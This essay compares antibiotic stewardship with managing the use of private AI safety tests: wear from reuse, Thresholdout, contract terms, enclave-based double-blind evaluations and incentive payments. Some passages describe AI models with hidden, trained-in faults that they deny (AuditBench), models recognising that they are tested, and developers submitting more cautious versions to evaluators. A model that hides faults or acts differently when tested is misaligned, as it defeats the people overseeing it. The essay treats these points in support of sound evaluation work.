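In their model of a hospital, people catch an infection, recover and can catch it again. Everyone who is infected recovers slowly without help, and doctors treat a fraction f of them with the drug, which speeds up recovery only if the bacteria are susceptible. Susceptible and resistant infections spread equally fast and clear up equally fast on their own. The only difference between them is that treatment removes susceptible infections at the extra rate f. Infections as a whole disappear at the extra rate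 f × w, because the drug works on only that share of them. The susceptible share therefore shrinks at the difference between the two rates, f − f × w, which gives:

rate of change of w = −f × w × (1 − w)

A drug that works on nearly every infection loses effectiveness slowly, because there are few resistant bacteria to take over. The loss is fastest when the drug works on half of infections, and then slows again. If doctors treat everyone, effectiveness falls about 6.5 times as fast at 50% as at 96%, so a new drug can look durable for years before it fails quickly. Nobody knows whether AI tests lose effectiveness along the same curve, but they might, so it makes sense to keep measuring a test that has worked well so far.

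Laxminarayan and Brown then ask what fraction of patients a planner should treat to get the greatest benefit over time. At any moment, treating more of them is worthwhile if:

w × I × (b + v) − c × I > μ × w × (1 − w)

Here I is the share of people infected, b is the benefit of a cure to the patient, v is the benefit to everyone else of one fewer infection, and c is the cost of the drug. The right-hand side is the user cost, where w × (1 − w) is the effectiveness lost by treating everyone and μ is the value of a unit of effectiveness kept for later. If the user cost is larger than the left-hand side, doctors should not use the drug at all for now.

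The term v has a counterpart in AI. A company that counts only its own gain from a test will undervalue catching a model that would have harmed other people.

### Why the model uses the better drug first

In the model, a hospital with two antibiotics that cost the same should use only the more effective one until its effectiveness falls to the level of the other, and then use both. Once both are in use, if one loses effectiveness a tenth as fast as the other, it should go to about ten times as many patients.

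Laxminarayan and Brown illustrated this with 12 years of records from Harborview Medical Center in Seattle. They put the initial effectiveness of tobramycin against one common hospital bacterium at 96%, and that of gentamicin at 81%. If costs were ignored, the best policy was to begin with tobramycin alone. Costs can change which drug should be used first. A course of tobramycin cost about $43 and one of gentamicin about $1, so if the two started out equally effective and a cure was worth $200, the hospital should use gentamicin alone for nine months before adding tobramycin. If a cure was worth $2,000, the price difference hardly mattered.

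Stewardship does the opposite, keeping the best drug in reserve. The two differ mainly because the model gives every cure the same value. If tomorrow's patient is no sicker than today's, a hospital gains nothing by giving today's patient the worse drug. Eric Kades, a law professor, objects in *Plagues, Policy, & Patents* that earlier work using this kind of economics left out the central problem, that treating minor infections now uses up drugs that could save lives later. His objection seems right, and it implies that a reserve makes sense only if some later uses are worth much more than the present ones, as the release decisions in the example are worth more than the routine check.

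The model also assumes that using one drug does not create resistance to the other, and that lost effectiveness never returns. But resistance may put bacteria at a disadvantage when no drug is present. Laxminarayan and Brown found such a disadvantage in their estimates from Harborview, but set it to zero in their calculations. If the disadvantage is included, effectiveness behaves more like a fish stock than like ore, because it recovers if people use little enough. *Bacterial Resistance and the Optimal Use of Antibiotics* (Laxminarayan, 2001) models that case. However, recovery takes much longer than the original loss, and resistance comes back faster when doctors reintroduce the drug. Kades doubts that resting a drug helps much.

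### Who has a reason to save

A planner would weigh the user cost, but the people who sell and use a drug may have no reason to. In *Antibiotic resistance, drug prices, and entry*, Jia and Ma (2026) compare different kinds of market using a two-period model where heavy use in the first period makes treatment more expensive in the second.

In a made-up case that follows their model, the values patients place on treatment are spread evenly between $0 and $100, and the drug costs nothing to make. If everyone takes it in the first year, resistance raises the cost of each treatment in the second year to $50. If fewer people take it, the cost rises proportionally less.

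| | Treated in year 1 | Treated in year 2 | Net benefit per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible use | 67% | 67% | $66.67 |
| Open access | 100% | 50% | $62.50 |
| Single owner, one price each year | 40% | 40% | $56.00 |

Under open access, any firm can make the drug, and competition pushes the price down to the cost of production. Everyone takes it in the first year, even people who hardly benefit, because no buyer or seller gains by holding back. A single owner takes the second year into account because its own costs will rise. But it also charges $60 to increase its profit, and that price shuts out many people whose treatment would be worth more than its full cost, including resistance.

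In this case the owner's high price does more damage than overuse. With other patterns of demand, overuse can do more damage, and Jia and Ma give conditions under which patients themselves are better off with a single owner. In their model, a single owner achieves the best possible level of use if it can ration the drug and charge a fixed fee for access, but it then keeps all of the gain.

Sellers can compete without open access. Kades describes a system in which the government works out the best number of doses for each period, say 100,000, and gives each of 1,000 firms a licence to make 100. No firm is big enough to raise the price, and none can make more than its share. The difficulty is that the government has to know the right number.

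That difficulty is part of Kades's case for patents that never expire. A tax on antibiotics would have to start at the right level and rise over time, and officials don't know enough about costs and demand to set it. Drug companies know more, and a permanent patent would give its owner an incentive to use that knowledge. Compared with competing firms that had secure shares of the stock, the owner would start at a higher price, raise it more slowly, and take longer to use up the drug. It might also hold some drugs in reserve for an epidemic, when they would be worth far more. Kades admits that the owner would charge too much at first.

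Patents that expire give owners a weaker reason to conserve a drug. As expiry approaches, the owner gains less and less from protecting a drug that others will soon sell, and *Intellectual Property and the Freedom Needed* (2018) describes the pressure to sell as much as possible before then. *How property rights and patents affect antibiotic resistance* (Horowitz and Moehring, 2004) argues that resistance tends to rise after the patent expires, because prices fall and no firm benefits from its own restraint. It presents longer patents as one solution, but a seriously limited one when other companies' antibiotics also make bacteria resistant to the patented drug. The owner then has little reason to sell less, because doing so would not protect the drug.

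The same limit applies to a private AI test. Its maker can refuse access, much as a patent owner can, but gains little by doing so if training on similar tests also makes its own less useful. In Jia and Ma's model, expecting a competitor with a better drug can also lead a firm to sell less now, to keep the newcomer out, or more, because it will soon have a smaller share of the market to protect.

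A large buyer could conserve the drug instead. Horowitz and Moehring point out that a national health insurer has a reason to prevent resistance now because it pays for it later. But insurance also makes the drug cheap for patients, who then use more of it. An insurer that negotiates a very low price can cause overuse even while the patent lasts.

Darrow, Sinha and Kesselheim (2018), in *When Markets Fail*, judge that 15 years of laws meant to make up for the weaknesses of patents in this market had limited success. Eswaran and Gallini (2018) propose designing patent and competition rules together, so that they guide both research and use. Kades considers one form of delinked payment, a one-off reward to the inventor followed by free competition, and rejects it for antibiotics because a price equal to the cost of production leads to too much use. A delinked scheme therefore needs a limit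 on use other than price.

### How many scores a test can give

Statisticians can calculate in advance part of the value that a held-out test will lose with use. The important distinction is whether people choose each query (a request for a score) based on earlier scores.

A test can score many models if the developer chooses them all before seeing any results. The number of items needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries, where each query scores one model, so going from 100 queries to 400 takes about 30% more items. But a developer who sees a score, changes the model and tests it again is learning about the items from the scores. The safe, traditional remedy is to use new items for every query, so four times as many queries need four times as many items.

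Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, showed that the owner of the data can do better by adding a little random noise to every answer. The number of items needed then grows with roughly the square root of the number of queries, so four times the queries require about twice the items, or somewhat more because the formula also contains a logarithm. But halving the permitted error multiplies the number of items needed by more than five.

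Noise helps because exact scores reveal details of individual test items. If a small change to a model raises its score by exactly one item, the developer has learned something about that item, and thousands of such clues add up. Noise hides the effect of any single item while leaving the average nearly right. The method comes from differential privacy, a branch of computer science that lets researchers publish facts about a group while revealing little about any one person in it.

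### Thresholdout

The same researchers developed a more economical method, Thresholdout, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015). It uses two sets of items drawn at random from the same source. The developer can do anything with the training set, but can reach the holdout set only through the algorithm. The owner of the holdout chooses a threshold, such as one percentage point, an amount of noise, and a budget. For each query, the algorithm then does the following:

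1. If the budget has run out, it refuses to answer.
2. Otherwise, it works out the average score on the training set and on the holdout set.
3. It checks whether the two averages differ by more than the threshold, after adding noise to the threshold.
4. If they do not, it returns the training score. The developer learns only that this score holds up.
5. If they do, it returns the holdout score with noise added, takes one unit off the budget and draws new noise for the threshold.

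Most of the saving comes from step 4. A developer whose models do as well on new items as on old ones learns almost nothing about the holdout, and so does almost no damage to it. Only queries that reveal overfitting (a training score that does not carry over to new items) use up the budget. The number of items needed grows roughly with the square root of the budget, and only slowly with the total number of queries. In terms of the earlier example, most queries have a user cost close to zero and a few have a large one.

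Dwork and colleagues tested the method on random data. They made up 10,000 attributes for each item and labelled the items by the equivalent of a coin toss, so that no method could predict the labels better than 50% of the time. Their simulated analyst looked for attributes that seemed to match the labels in both the training set and the holdout, then combined the best 500. An ordinary holdout of 10,000 items put the accuracy of the result at over 63%. The analyst had used the holdout to pick the attributes, so it could no longer give a fair verdict on them. With Thresholdout in between, the reported accuracy stayed within about four points of the truth. (The researchers used settings outside the range that their proof covers.)

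An AI test could work in much the same way. The maker would write one large pool of items, publish a random half for practice and keep the rest private. Suppose a developer trains its model on the practice half until it scores 95% there, but only 70% on the private half. The developer would receive a figure close to 70%, and the budget would fall by one.

The guarantee fails if the private items leak into the model's training data, regardless of the noise or the budget. The proof assumes that the developer learns about the holdout only through the algorithm's answers. A model trained on both halves may score 95% on both, in which case the algorithm detects no difference, confirms the 95% and uses none of the budget.

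The proof shows that a score is close to what the model would get on all items of the same kind, but not that such items measure safety. For example, a model that refuses nearly everything would also score well on new items from a jailbreak test, so Thresholdout would probably leave its high score unchanged.

These methods also need many items. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, found that the square-root guarantees beat simple splitting only when the number of items and the number of rounds are both large. The guarantees have to hold even against someone trying as hard as possible to overfit, so they are very conservative for everyone else. The paper's own method, Guess and Check, makes an estimate with a margin of error and verifies it against a holdout. In the paper's experiments, it did better than splitting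 from about 2,000 items.

With a smaller test, splitting the items may be the best choice. The maker of a test with 1,000 items could give each of ten release decisions its own 100. Nobody would use any item twice, which would avoid the harm from repeated use, but each score would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points instead of 3. This is a serious drawback when a decision depends on a small difference.

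### When saving is the mistake

Using a tool too little can do as much harm as using it too much. In Laxminarayan and Brown's model, a patient with a curable infection who does not get the drug recovers slowly and meanwhile infects other people. A hospital could also end up never using its stronger drug if it started with the weaker one and waited for the two to become equally effective, because the weaker drug would only become less effective.

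Suppose that, to protect its test, the company in the earlier example uses it for only three of the ten releases, and by the end models have become too capable for the test to tell them apart. The company has made seven release decisions without a test that would have helped, and has received about $5.7 million of value instead of $16.05 million. The loss of over $10 million is more than three times the net cost of allowing a routine check before every release.

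Fast progress in AI makes this mistake more likely, because it shortens the period worth saving for. In the example, the user cost of an extra check depends on how many release decisions the test will still be good for:

| Wear per use | Ten decisions left | Three left | One left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.80 million | $0.29 million | $0.10 million |
| 1% | $0.19 million | $0.06 million | $0.02 million |
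| 0.5% | $0.10 million | $0.03 million | $0.01 million |

At 1% wear, the company should refuse the $0.1 million routine check if the test will last for ten more releases, but allow it if the test will last for three. Nobody will know exactly how many releases the test will last. If it has a 30% chance of becoming useless before each release after the first, the effect is almost the same as knowing that it will last for three.

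An antibiotic that doctors rarely use can keep its value for decades, although better drugs may overtake it. A fixed set of test questions, by contrast, may become too easy for new models within a year or two, even if no one has used it. The case for saving a tool is stronger if it will still work on later models, as a good method for detecting misalignment might.

The case for holding a tool in reserve is also stronger if a much more important decision may be coming, as in Kades's example of an epidemic. At 5% wear, it would be worth refusing even an ordinary $2 million release check if the test would be worth more than $40 million for a single later decision. If there is a 50% chance that the decision arises while the test still works, the threshold rises to $80 million. Anyone who wants to keep a tool in reserve should be able to say what they are keeping it for and roughly how likely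 they are to need it before it is out of date.

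## Deciding who may use the tool, and on what terms

An owner who has worked out how much use is best still has to enforce that limit. A flat fee makes this harder because extra runs are then almost free. In the earlier example, one company owned the test and made all ten release decisions, so it bore the whole loss from a routine check. If ten companies instead share the test for a flat fee and have one release each, a routine check is still worth $0.1 million to the company that runs it and still costs the group about $0.80 million. But each company loses only 5% of what the test is worth to its own release. That loss is less than $0.1 million for every company except the first in line, so the other nine gain by running the check. If all nine do so before the first release, the checks are worth about $0.74 million in total, but the test's value to the releases falls by about $5.9 million.

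### How hospitals ration antibiotics

Hospital doctors don't pay for the drugs they prescribe either, so hospitals rely on rules. Many start from a list such as the World Health Organization's, which sorts antibiotics into an Access group for common infections, a Watch group with a higher risk of resistance, and a Reserve group for use as a last resort. Many hospitals also require doctors to get an infection specialist's approval before prescribing a restricted drug.

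Other rules apply after treatment has begun. NHS England, which leads the English health service, recommends a procedure that stops an antibiotic prescription after 72 hours unless a doctor has reviewed it. In a trial across 39 hospitals, the procedure led to a lasting fall in antibiotic use and did not increase deaths. Hospitals also audit prescribing. Drawing on interviews with staff at hospitals that had cut their use of Watch and Reserve drugs by 10%, NHS England advises other hospitals to search their data for departments with high use and little specialist oversight.

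Even so, progress is slow. The Access group's share of hospital use in England rose from 50.6% in 2019–20 to 52.3% in 2024–25, against a target of 61% by 2029, and total hospital use per head rose by nearly 4%. Developers will probably need stricter rules than doctors because they have more to gain from overuse.

### Terms for a private test

The table gives terms for a made-up contract between the maker of a private safety test and the developers who use it.

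| Term | Example | Closest hospital rule |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted decisions | Developers may use the test only to decide whether to release a model | Reserve list |
| Cap on runs | Each company gets four runs a year, and approval for a run lapses after 30 days | Specialist approval, 72-hour stop |
| Limited feedback | The developer learns only whether the model passed | Laboratory reports that omit last-resort drugs if ordinary ones will work |
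| No training on the contents | The ban covers the questions, the model's answers and the verdicts | None |
| Logs | The maker records every run and looks for unusual use each quarter | Audit of prescribing |
| Replacement | The maker writes new questions when scores on the used half run 5 points ahead of the sealed half | None |
| Retirement | The maker publishes all the questions after 18 months | None |

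The cap should apply to each developer, not each model. Otherwise a developer could enter 27 versions, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena, and get a fresh allowance for each. Repeat runs of the same model should also count toward the cap.

A test can be smaller if the developer learns only whether a model passed, rather than its exact score. Ten pass-or-fail results can form at most 1,024 different sequences, while ten scores on a 1,000-question test, each with 1,001 possible values, can form about 10^30. Each sequence could lead the developer to a different final model, and the test has to be large enough to evaluate any of these models fairly. The number of questions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of sequences, so exact scores need roughly ten times as many questions as pass-or-fail results for the same worst-case guarantee.

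A developer who learns only that a model failed has little idea what to fix. As a compromise, the tool's maker can describe the type of failure and share a few of the questions the model failed, then count those questions as used up and replace them.

A flat fee also gives the maker a reason to refuse requests, because each run takes work and brings in no extra money. The contract should therefore require the maker to carry out any permitted run within, say, two weeks. British antibiotic contracts likewise combine a fixed fee with duties on supply and stewardship.

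The ban on training is the hardest term to enforce. Developers can break it by accident, much as Anthropic unintentionally trained against its models' written reasoning. Withholding the questions from developers prevents them from accidentally training on them.

### A test that neither side can read

Keeping the questions from the developer is difficult when the model is also private, because the model has to answer them. If the tester sends the questions to the developer's servers, the developer can store them. If the developer instead sends the tester the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it risks losing its most valuable property. In August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind pilot that avoided both problems.

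The pilot used a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer in which the processor encrypts everything held in memory, so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. The processor also contains a secret key from the factory. It uses the key to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running, which is a short code that changes if anyone changes the software. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out the procedure:

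1. The developer prepares the model and the program that runs it. The tester prepares the questions and the scoring program.
2. One of them rents the machine and starts the enclave. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each side asks for the signed fingerprint and checks that it matches the software they agreed on.
4. If the two programs have to fit together closely, each side can supply a dummy model or dummy questions for the other to practise with.
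5. Both sides upload their real material. They may black out secret parts of their code, but a checking tool confirms that those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
6. Each side reviews the other's code and approves the run.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever side, or both, the two had agreed on. It then shuts down.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, with questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then ran its own questions about harmful content. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the testers could not see the weights and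 that Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the model's responses. The non-profit OpenMined, which published that report, wrote the software that coordinated the exchange. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried an earlier version in 2024, but only with a public model and public questions.

Trask and colleagues put the extra computing cost at under 5%. That figure comes from a 2023 article by Nvidia, which makes the chip, not from the pilot. They think the legal agreements and code review are now a bigger obstacle than computing. Funders of such tests will probably pay mainly for lawyers and engineers, at least until the procedure becomes routine.

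### Whom the tester still has to trust

An enclave should protect its contents unless the cloud company and the chip maker work together to break in. But in this pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that signed and verified the fingerprints. Google could not rewrite the model's program to use only open-source components within the project, so some of the code remained closed to inspection. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also could not rebuild every part of the software to check its fingerprint themselves.

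The testers therefore still depended on Google a good deal, though much less than if they had sent it the questions. A later test could reduce that dependence by using another company's cloud and an independent service to verify the fingerprints, but everyone would still have to trust the chip makers.

If the enclave works, it prevents the most direct kind of wear, because the developer can't train on questions it never receives. It also stops the model from looking up answers, as long as the test doesn't need internet access. Since both sides have to approve every run, the tester can enforce the cap and keep a complete log.

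It doesn't prevent selection, because scores alone can wear out a test, as they did in Chen and colleagues' experiments, so the cap and the limits on feedback still matter. It also doesn't reduce contamination from the published material behind the questions. The model may also recognise that it is being tested, and if its developer can't read the responses, only the tester can look for signs of this.

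A double-blind run also does not show, by itself, that the model in the enclave is the one customers will get. A developer could submit a more cautious version. The contract could help by requiring the enclave to record a fingerprint of the weights, which an auditor could compare with the released model.

### When AI companies want to buy the test

The maker of a test can also leak its questions, and may have a good financial reason to do so. AI companies buy large numbers of training environments, which are simulated settings, such as a copy of an office program, where a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the attempts. Training reinforces whatever scored well. A test also consists of tasks and a grader, so its maker can often sell the same material for training.

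Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people in this business for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, and an exclusive deal cost four or five times as much as a non-exclusive one. An employee of one supplier estimated that requests for training environments outnumbered requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. A researcher thought the people best at making environments were probably those who "create benchmarks that actually get used". AI companies would thus most like to hire the makers of good tests for training work.

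Estimates of the whole market vary widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. In *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, the investment firm Wing VC put Anthropic's actual spending in the tens of millions of dollars a year, but expected AI companies' total spending to grow three to five times into 2026.

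Individual suppliers have grown fast. *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reports a September investment round. *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue* (Shao, 2026) describes a Paris company with about 30 staff that turns office records into training environments. The revenue figure is the company's own, extrapolated from two months. Ooak's founder got the idea at an earlier firm, which approached OpenAI about building a maths tutor. OpenAI was more interested in the firm's maths problems and answers, and bought them to train its models.

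Some companies sell both measurement and training for AI models. Halluminate tests models on financial work to find their weaknesses, then builds training environments aimed at those weaknesses (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*). Its chief executive says that four of the five leading American AI companies with closed models pay for its work, and estimates that the environments must double in complexity every six to eight months to remain useful for training. Test material probably loses its resale value at a similar speed, so a maker tempted to sell it has a reason to do so early, while the test is still in use.

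Suppose a private test has 1,000 tasks that would sell at the prices Barber and Denain found. Selling the whole set to one buyer would bring in $200,000 to $2 million, or $800,000 to $10 million if the sale were exclusive. If five companies instead each buy four runs a year at $20,000 a run, the test earns $600,000 over the 18 months before it retires. The maker could easily earn more by selling the tasks, especially if stewardship keeps the number of runs low. Short safety questions would sell for much less than simulated office work, and it isn't clear how much AI companies would pay for them, so the temptation to sell will be weaker for some tests.

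A flat fee doesn't remove this temptation, because a maker could collect the fee and still sell the questions. The contract has to forbid such sales. It should also forbid selling the grader, close copies of the questions, or records of how models failed, since any of these could help a developer train for the test.

It is harder to write contract terms that cover people than terms that cover files. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a speaker from the data supplier Mercor describes teams of experts who build both tests and training environments. An expert who writes a private test question in March can write a similar training task in April without copying anything. The contract could bar a test's writers from related training work until the test is retired, but they would want payment for the work they turn down.

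Any ban also needs a penalty large enough to deter the maker. If a secret sale would earn $2 million and the payer has a 50% chance of discovering it, the maker must stand to lose more than $4 million. A small company may not have that much to lose, so the payer could hold back part of the fee until the test is retired and an inspection finds no sign of a sale. A comparison with the sealed half of the questions won't reveal the sale if the maker sold both halves, so someone other than the maker should hold the sealed half or write new questions for the final check.

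### Public methods and secret questions

Security engineers are wary of systems that depend on secrecy. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs tend to leak, and experts can't find the faults in a design they have never seen. A safety test that works only while its contents are secret seems to break Kerckhoffs's rule.

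The usual reply is that a test can have a public method and secret questions, with the questions serving as the key. AILuminate works this way. MLCommons publishes the hazard types it covers and the criteria for judging responses. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts in each language and another 12,000 private ones for the official test. Developers can study and train on the practice prompts, and critics can examine them.

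Comparing private test questions to a key is helpful but imperfect. A good key is random, so seeing one reveals nothing about the next, and replacing it takes almost no effort. Test questions resemble one another because they measure the same thing, so a developer can learn a lot about the private questions from the practice set. Writing new questions also takes time and skill.

Some detectors depend on their method staying secret. If a detector looks for a particular pattern in a model's internal activity, a developer who knows the pattern can train against it, even without access to the detector. Another researcher may discover the pattern and publish it. A funder should probably pay less for such a tool than for one that would still work after its method became public, because nobody can promise how long the secret will last.

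Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the questions. Some may have wrong answers or penalise a model for reasonable behaviour, and a developer whose model fails has no way to contest the result. Publishing the questions when the test is retired helps only later. Until then, independent reviewers could examine a random sample under a confidentiality agreement. If one question in 20 is faulty, a sample of 100 has more than a 99% chance of including at least one faulty question. The maker could then publish the sampled questions and replace them, so that the public also has evidence of the test's quality.

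### A simulation of private benchmarks

A score may not measure what people think it measures, even if the test is kept secret. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), Dave, Truong and colleagues at Stanford and the University of British Columbia simulated a market with six AI developers, an organisation that publishes benchmarks, a regulator, four types of funder, the news media and 51 groups of consumers. Each developer's model had six abilities, including reasoning, knowledge and safety. Over 40 rounds, developers decided where to invest, partly on the basis of benchmark scores, and consumers chose among the models.

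The researchers ran the simulation with all 13 benchmarks public and again with all of them private. Language models made the decisions of the developers, the regulator and the funders in ten runs of each kind, and fixed rules made them in another 50 of each. For each benchmark, the researchers then measured the gap between a model's score and the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs best matched that benchmark.

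In the runs with language models, going private narrowed the gap on 10 of the 13 benchmarks and widened it on three (instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning). In the runs with fixed rules, it narrowed the gap on nine and widened it on four.

The cause is that the simulation assumes a private benchmark weights the six abilities somewhat differently from the public one. Suppose a model scores 60 on medical knowledge and 80 on reasoning. If a clinical benchmark counts knowledge for 65% and reasoning for 35%, the model gets 67. If the private questions happen to count the two equally, it gets 70, though it serves patients and doctors no better. In the simulation, developers had become stronger in reasoning than in knowledge because most of the other benchmarks rewarded reasoning.

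This is weaker evidence about secrecy than it may appear, because the consistent pattern disappeared when Dave and colleagues kept the weights the same and made only the reporting private. In the runs with fixed rules, over 90% of the change came from applying different weights to the same models, and hardly any from developers changing what they built. This was true both of benchmarks that improved and of those that got worse. The simulation doesn't model leaks or memorised questions separately, so it can't show how much wear a private test avoids.

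The researchers also had to define consumer satisfaction themselves. Counting only the consumers most concerned with safety reverses the result for four of the 13 benchmarks. The choice of benchmarks also affects the results. Clinical and legal reasoning never got worse in the fixed-rule runs when the initial set of benchmarks included a test of specialist knowledge. Dave and colleagues offer the results as hypotheses to test on real leaderboards.

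A test's maker should make sure that the secret questions measure what the maker has publicly said the test measures. Randomly splitting one pool of questions into a practice half and a private half would avoid the difference in weights that causes these results, and the procedure for estimating wear already requires such a split.

### AuditBench and the case for publication

Sometimes publishing everything is better. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 language models that they had trained to have hidden faults. Each model has one of 14 faults, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country, and has been trained not to admit it. Others can then test an auditing tool by seeing whether it helps an investigator find the fault. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, also published the training data, the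 code used to make the models, and an AI agent that carries out the investigations.

The agent ran 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools. With ordinary conversation alone, it found the fault 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool uses a second model to write many varied openings for the faulty model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. A tool that pushes a model's internal activity towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%. Some tools that produced good evidence in separate tests didn't help the agent, because it used them too little or couldn't tell useful clues from noise.

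Earlier studies had only a handful of such models, so their results were hard to generalise. Publishing a shared set helps far more people than keeping it private, because other researchers can use it to test their own tools, compare them fairly, and find mistakes in the models or the scoring.

AuditBench could lose some of its value with use, because toolmakers could tune their tools to its 56 models. The researchers used 12 of the models while developing their own tools. AuditBench also shows how well models can learn to defeat a known method of questioning. Sheshadri and colleagues report that one type of model admitted its fault in about 51% of responses to prompts designed to draw out an admission before the training against confession, and in about 2% afterwards.

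But replacing a worn model is fairly cheap, because anyone can use the published programs to train another one with a different fault. The user cost is therefore low, so there is little reason to ration a test whose main value comes from wide use. A funder who also wants a reliable final check on auditing tools could pay for 20 new models made by the same public method and keep only their faults secret.

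## Setting the size of the payment

The lower bound on the payment for a reserve tool is the least that will persuade anyone to build it, so it has to cover the cost of the work, the risk of failure and the wait for the money. The upper bound is what the tool is worth if people use it in the best way. If builders need more than that, the funder should spend the money on something else.

### The bounds for the hypothetical test

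In the earlier example of a private test that informs ten release decisions, the upper bound is about $16.05 million. Suppose each attempt to build the test costs $6 million and half of all attempts fail. A builder who is paid only on success needs $12 million, because a working test takes two attempts on average. Any payment between $12 million and $16.05 million leaves both sides better off.

These figures assume that each use removes 5% of the test's remaining strength. At 15%, the test is worth only about $10.7 million, so any payment large enough for the builder would exceed the test's value. The smallest payment that is enough for the builder and the largest payment worth making are equal at about 12% wear per use. Loose access rules also narrow the gap between them. If the test were used as a routine check before every release, its value for release decisions would be only about $12.5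 million.

An offer of $12 million attracts one builder, who has a 50% chance of producing nothing. With two builders, the chance of getting at least one working test rises to 75%. But if they would split the payment when both succeed, the offer has to be $16 million to attract them both, which is almost all that the test is worth.

The Center for Global Development's *How Big Should a Pull Incentive Be?* introduces a calculator for sizing such payments. The funder enters the cost of an attempt, its chance of success, and the desired probability of at least one success. For a vaccine against methane from livestock, the Center assumes $1.8 million an attempt, a 3% chance of success and a target of 70%, which implies about 40 attempts. Those attempts cost about $72 million in today's money, but the payout comes to $952 million, partly because it arrives years later.

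### Outterson's estimates for antibiotics

*Estimating The Appropriate Size Of Global Pull Incentives For Antibacterial Medicines* (Outterson, 2021) gives the best-known recent estimates of the lower bound for antibiotics. Its model follows a drug for 26 years, from the first promising compounds to the arrival of generic copies. Each phase of development has a cost, a length and a chance of success. The model converts all later costs and income into their value on the day a company decides whether to invest, and Outterson looked for the payment that would make the total positive.

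| Form of payment | Starting point | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription over ten years, no other income from the drug | Early research | $4.2 billion | $3.3–8.9 billion |
| Subscription over ten years, no other income from the drug | Drug ready for mid-stage trials | $3.1 billion | $2.2–4.8 billion |
| Lump sum at approval, developer also keeps sales income | Early research | $2.2 billion | $1.5–4.8 billion |
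| Lump sum at approval, developer also keeps sales income | Drug ready for mid-stage trials | $1.6 billion | $0.9–2.6 billion |

These are worldwide totals for one drug. The subscriptions are larger because the developer must supply the drug for no further payment and waits longer for the money, as the blog Healthcare Economist explains. In a newsletter about the paper, Outterson (2021) points out that the lump sums look cheaper than they are, because health systems still pay for each dose as well. Without either kind of payment, a drug would need sales of about $1.9 billion in its best year, and only two antibacterial drugs launched since 2000 have passed even $1 billion.

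Most earlier studies estimated about $1 billion to $2 billion. In *Incentivising New Antibiotics*, Brassel, Firth and colleagues (2023) trace part of the difference to costs after approval. One European project put these at $10 million, while another study used $354 million. Outterson had co-written two of the reports whose estimates he now considers too low. His university paid for the new work, and Pfizer gave him its internal model as a starting point. He also runs CARB-X, which funds antibiotic developers, but he published the whole model so that others could change the assumptions.

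Evans, Meyer and Conti (2024), in *Sizing A Market Entry Reward for the Development of New Antibiotics*, instead estimated the annual return that a given payment would bring investors. An 11% return requires $260 million a year for ten years, or $2.6 billion in total. A 6% return requires $150 million a year, and an 18% return requires $500 million. They also assumed that the drug would earn up to $50 million a year from sales, so their total should be lower than Outterson's for a full subscription. In their model, the chance of success in a phase of trials affected the result considerably more than the cost of that phase did. For an AI tool, a funder should therefore probably put more effort into estimating how many attempts will fail than into checking each builder's budget.

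### The price of waiting

The $12 million for the hypothetical test assumes that the builder gets paid as soon as it spends the money. If investors require a 15% annual return, a two-year wait raises the sum to about $15.9 million, just inside the upper bound. A three-year wait raises it to $18.3 million, which is above the bound, so the deal is no longer worth making.

A public funder can usually raise money at a lower rate than a private developer. *Economics of Public Antibiotics Development* (Okhravi, 2020) used rates of 9% to 24% a year for private developers and 3.5% to 4.5% for the public. If the funder delays a payment, it saves a little interest but has to offer the developer a much larger payment. *The future of antibiotics*, a 2014 review, calls payments that come only after approval highly inefficient for this reason.

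Paying part of the money early can make the three-year case workable. Suppose the funder gives each builder a $3 million grant at the start. The builder then risks only $3 million of its own and needs about $9.1 million on success. A working test takes two attempts on average, so the funder also spends $6 million on grants. That brings the average total to about $15.1 million, or $15.9 million with 4% interest on the grants. But the funder loses its grant whenever an attempt fails.

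Evans and colleagues suggest a milestone payment, such as paying part of the reward when a drug completes mid-stage trials. For an AI tool, the milestone might be a prototype detector that finds most of the faults in a small set of models prepared by someone else. The funder takes on less risk than with a grant, because builders who fail early get nothing.

Okhravi also asks whether the public should pay for development directly. In simulations of antibiotics for six kinds of infection, late prizes could cost more than direct funding, even when public management wasted some of the money. In the example with a two-year wait, a funder that borrows at 4% could save money by paying for the work directly unless its own inefficiency added more than 22% to the costs. That limit is fairly easy to meet, but the comparison assumes that a public funder would choose builders as good as those who would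 risk their own money.

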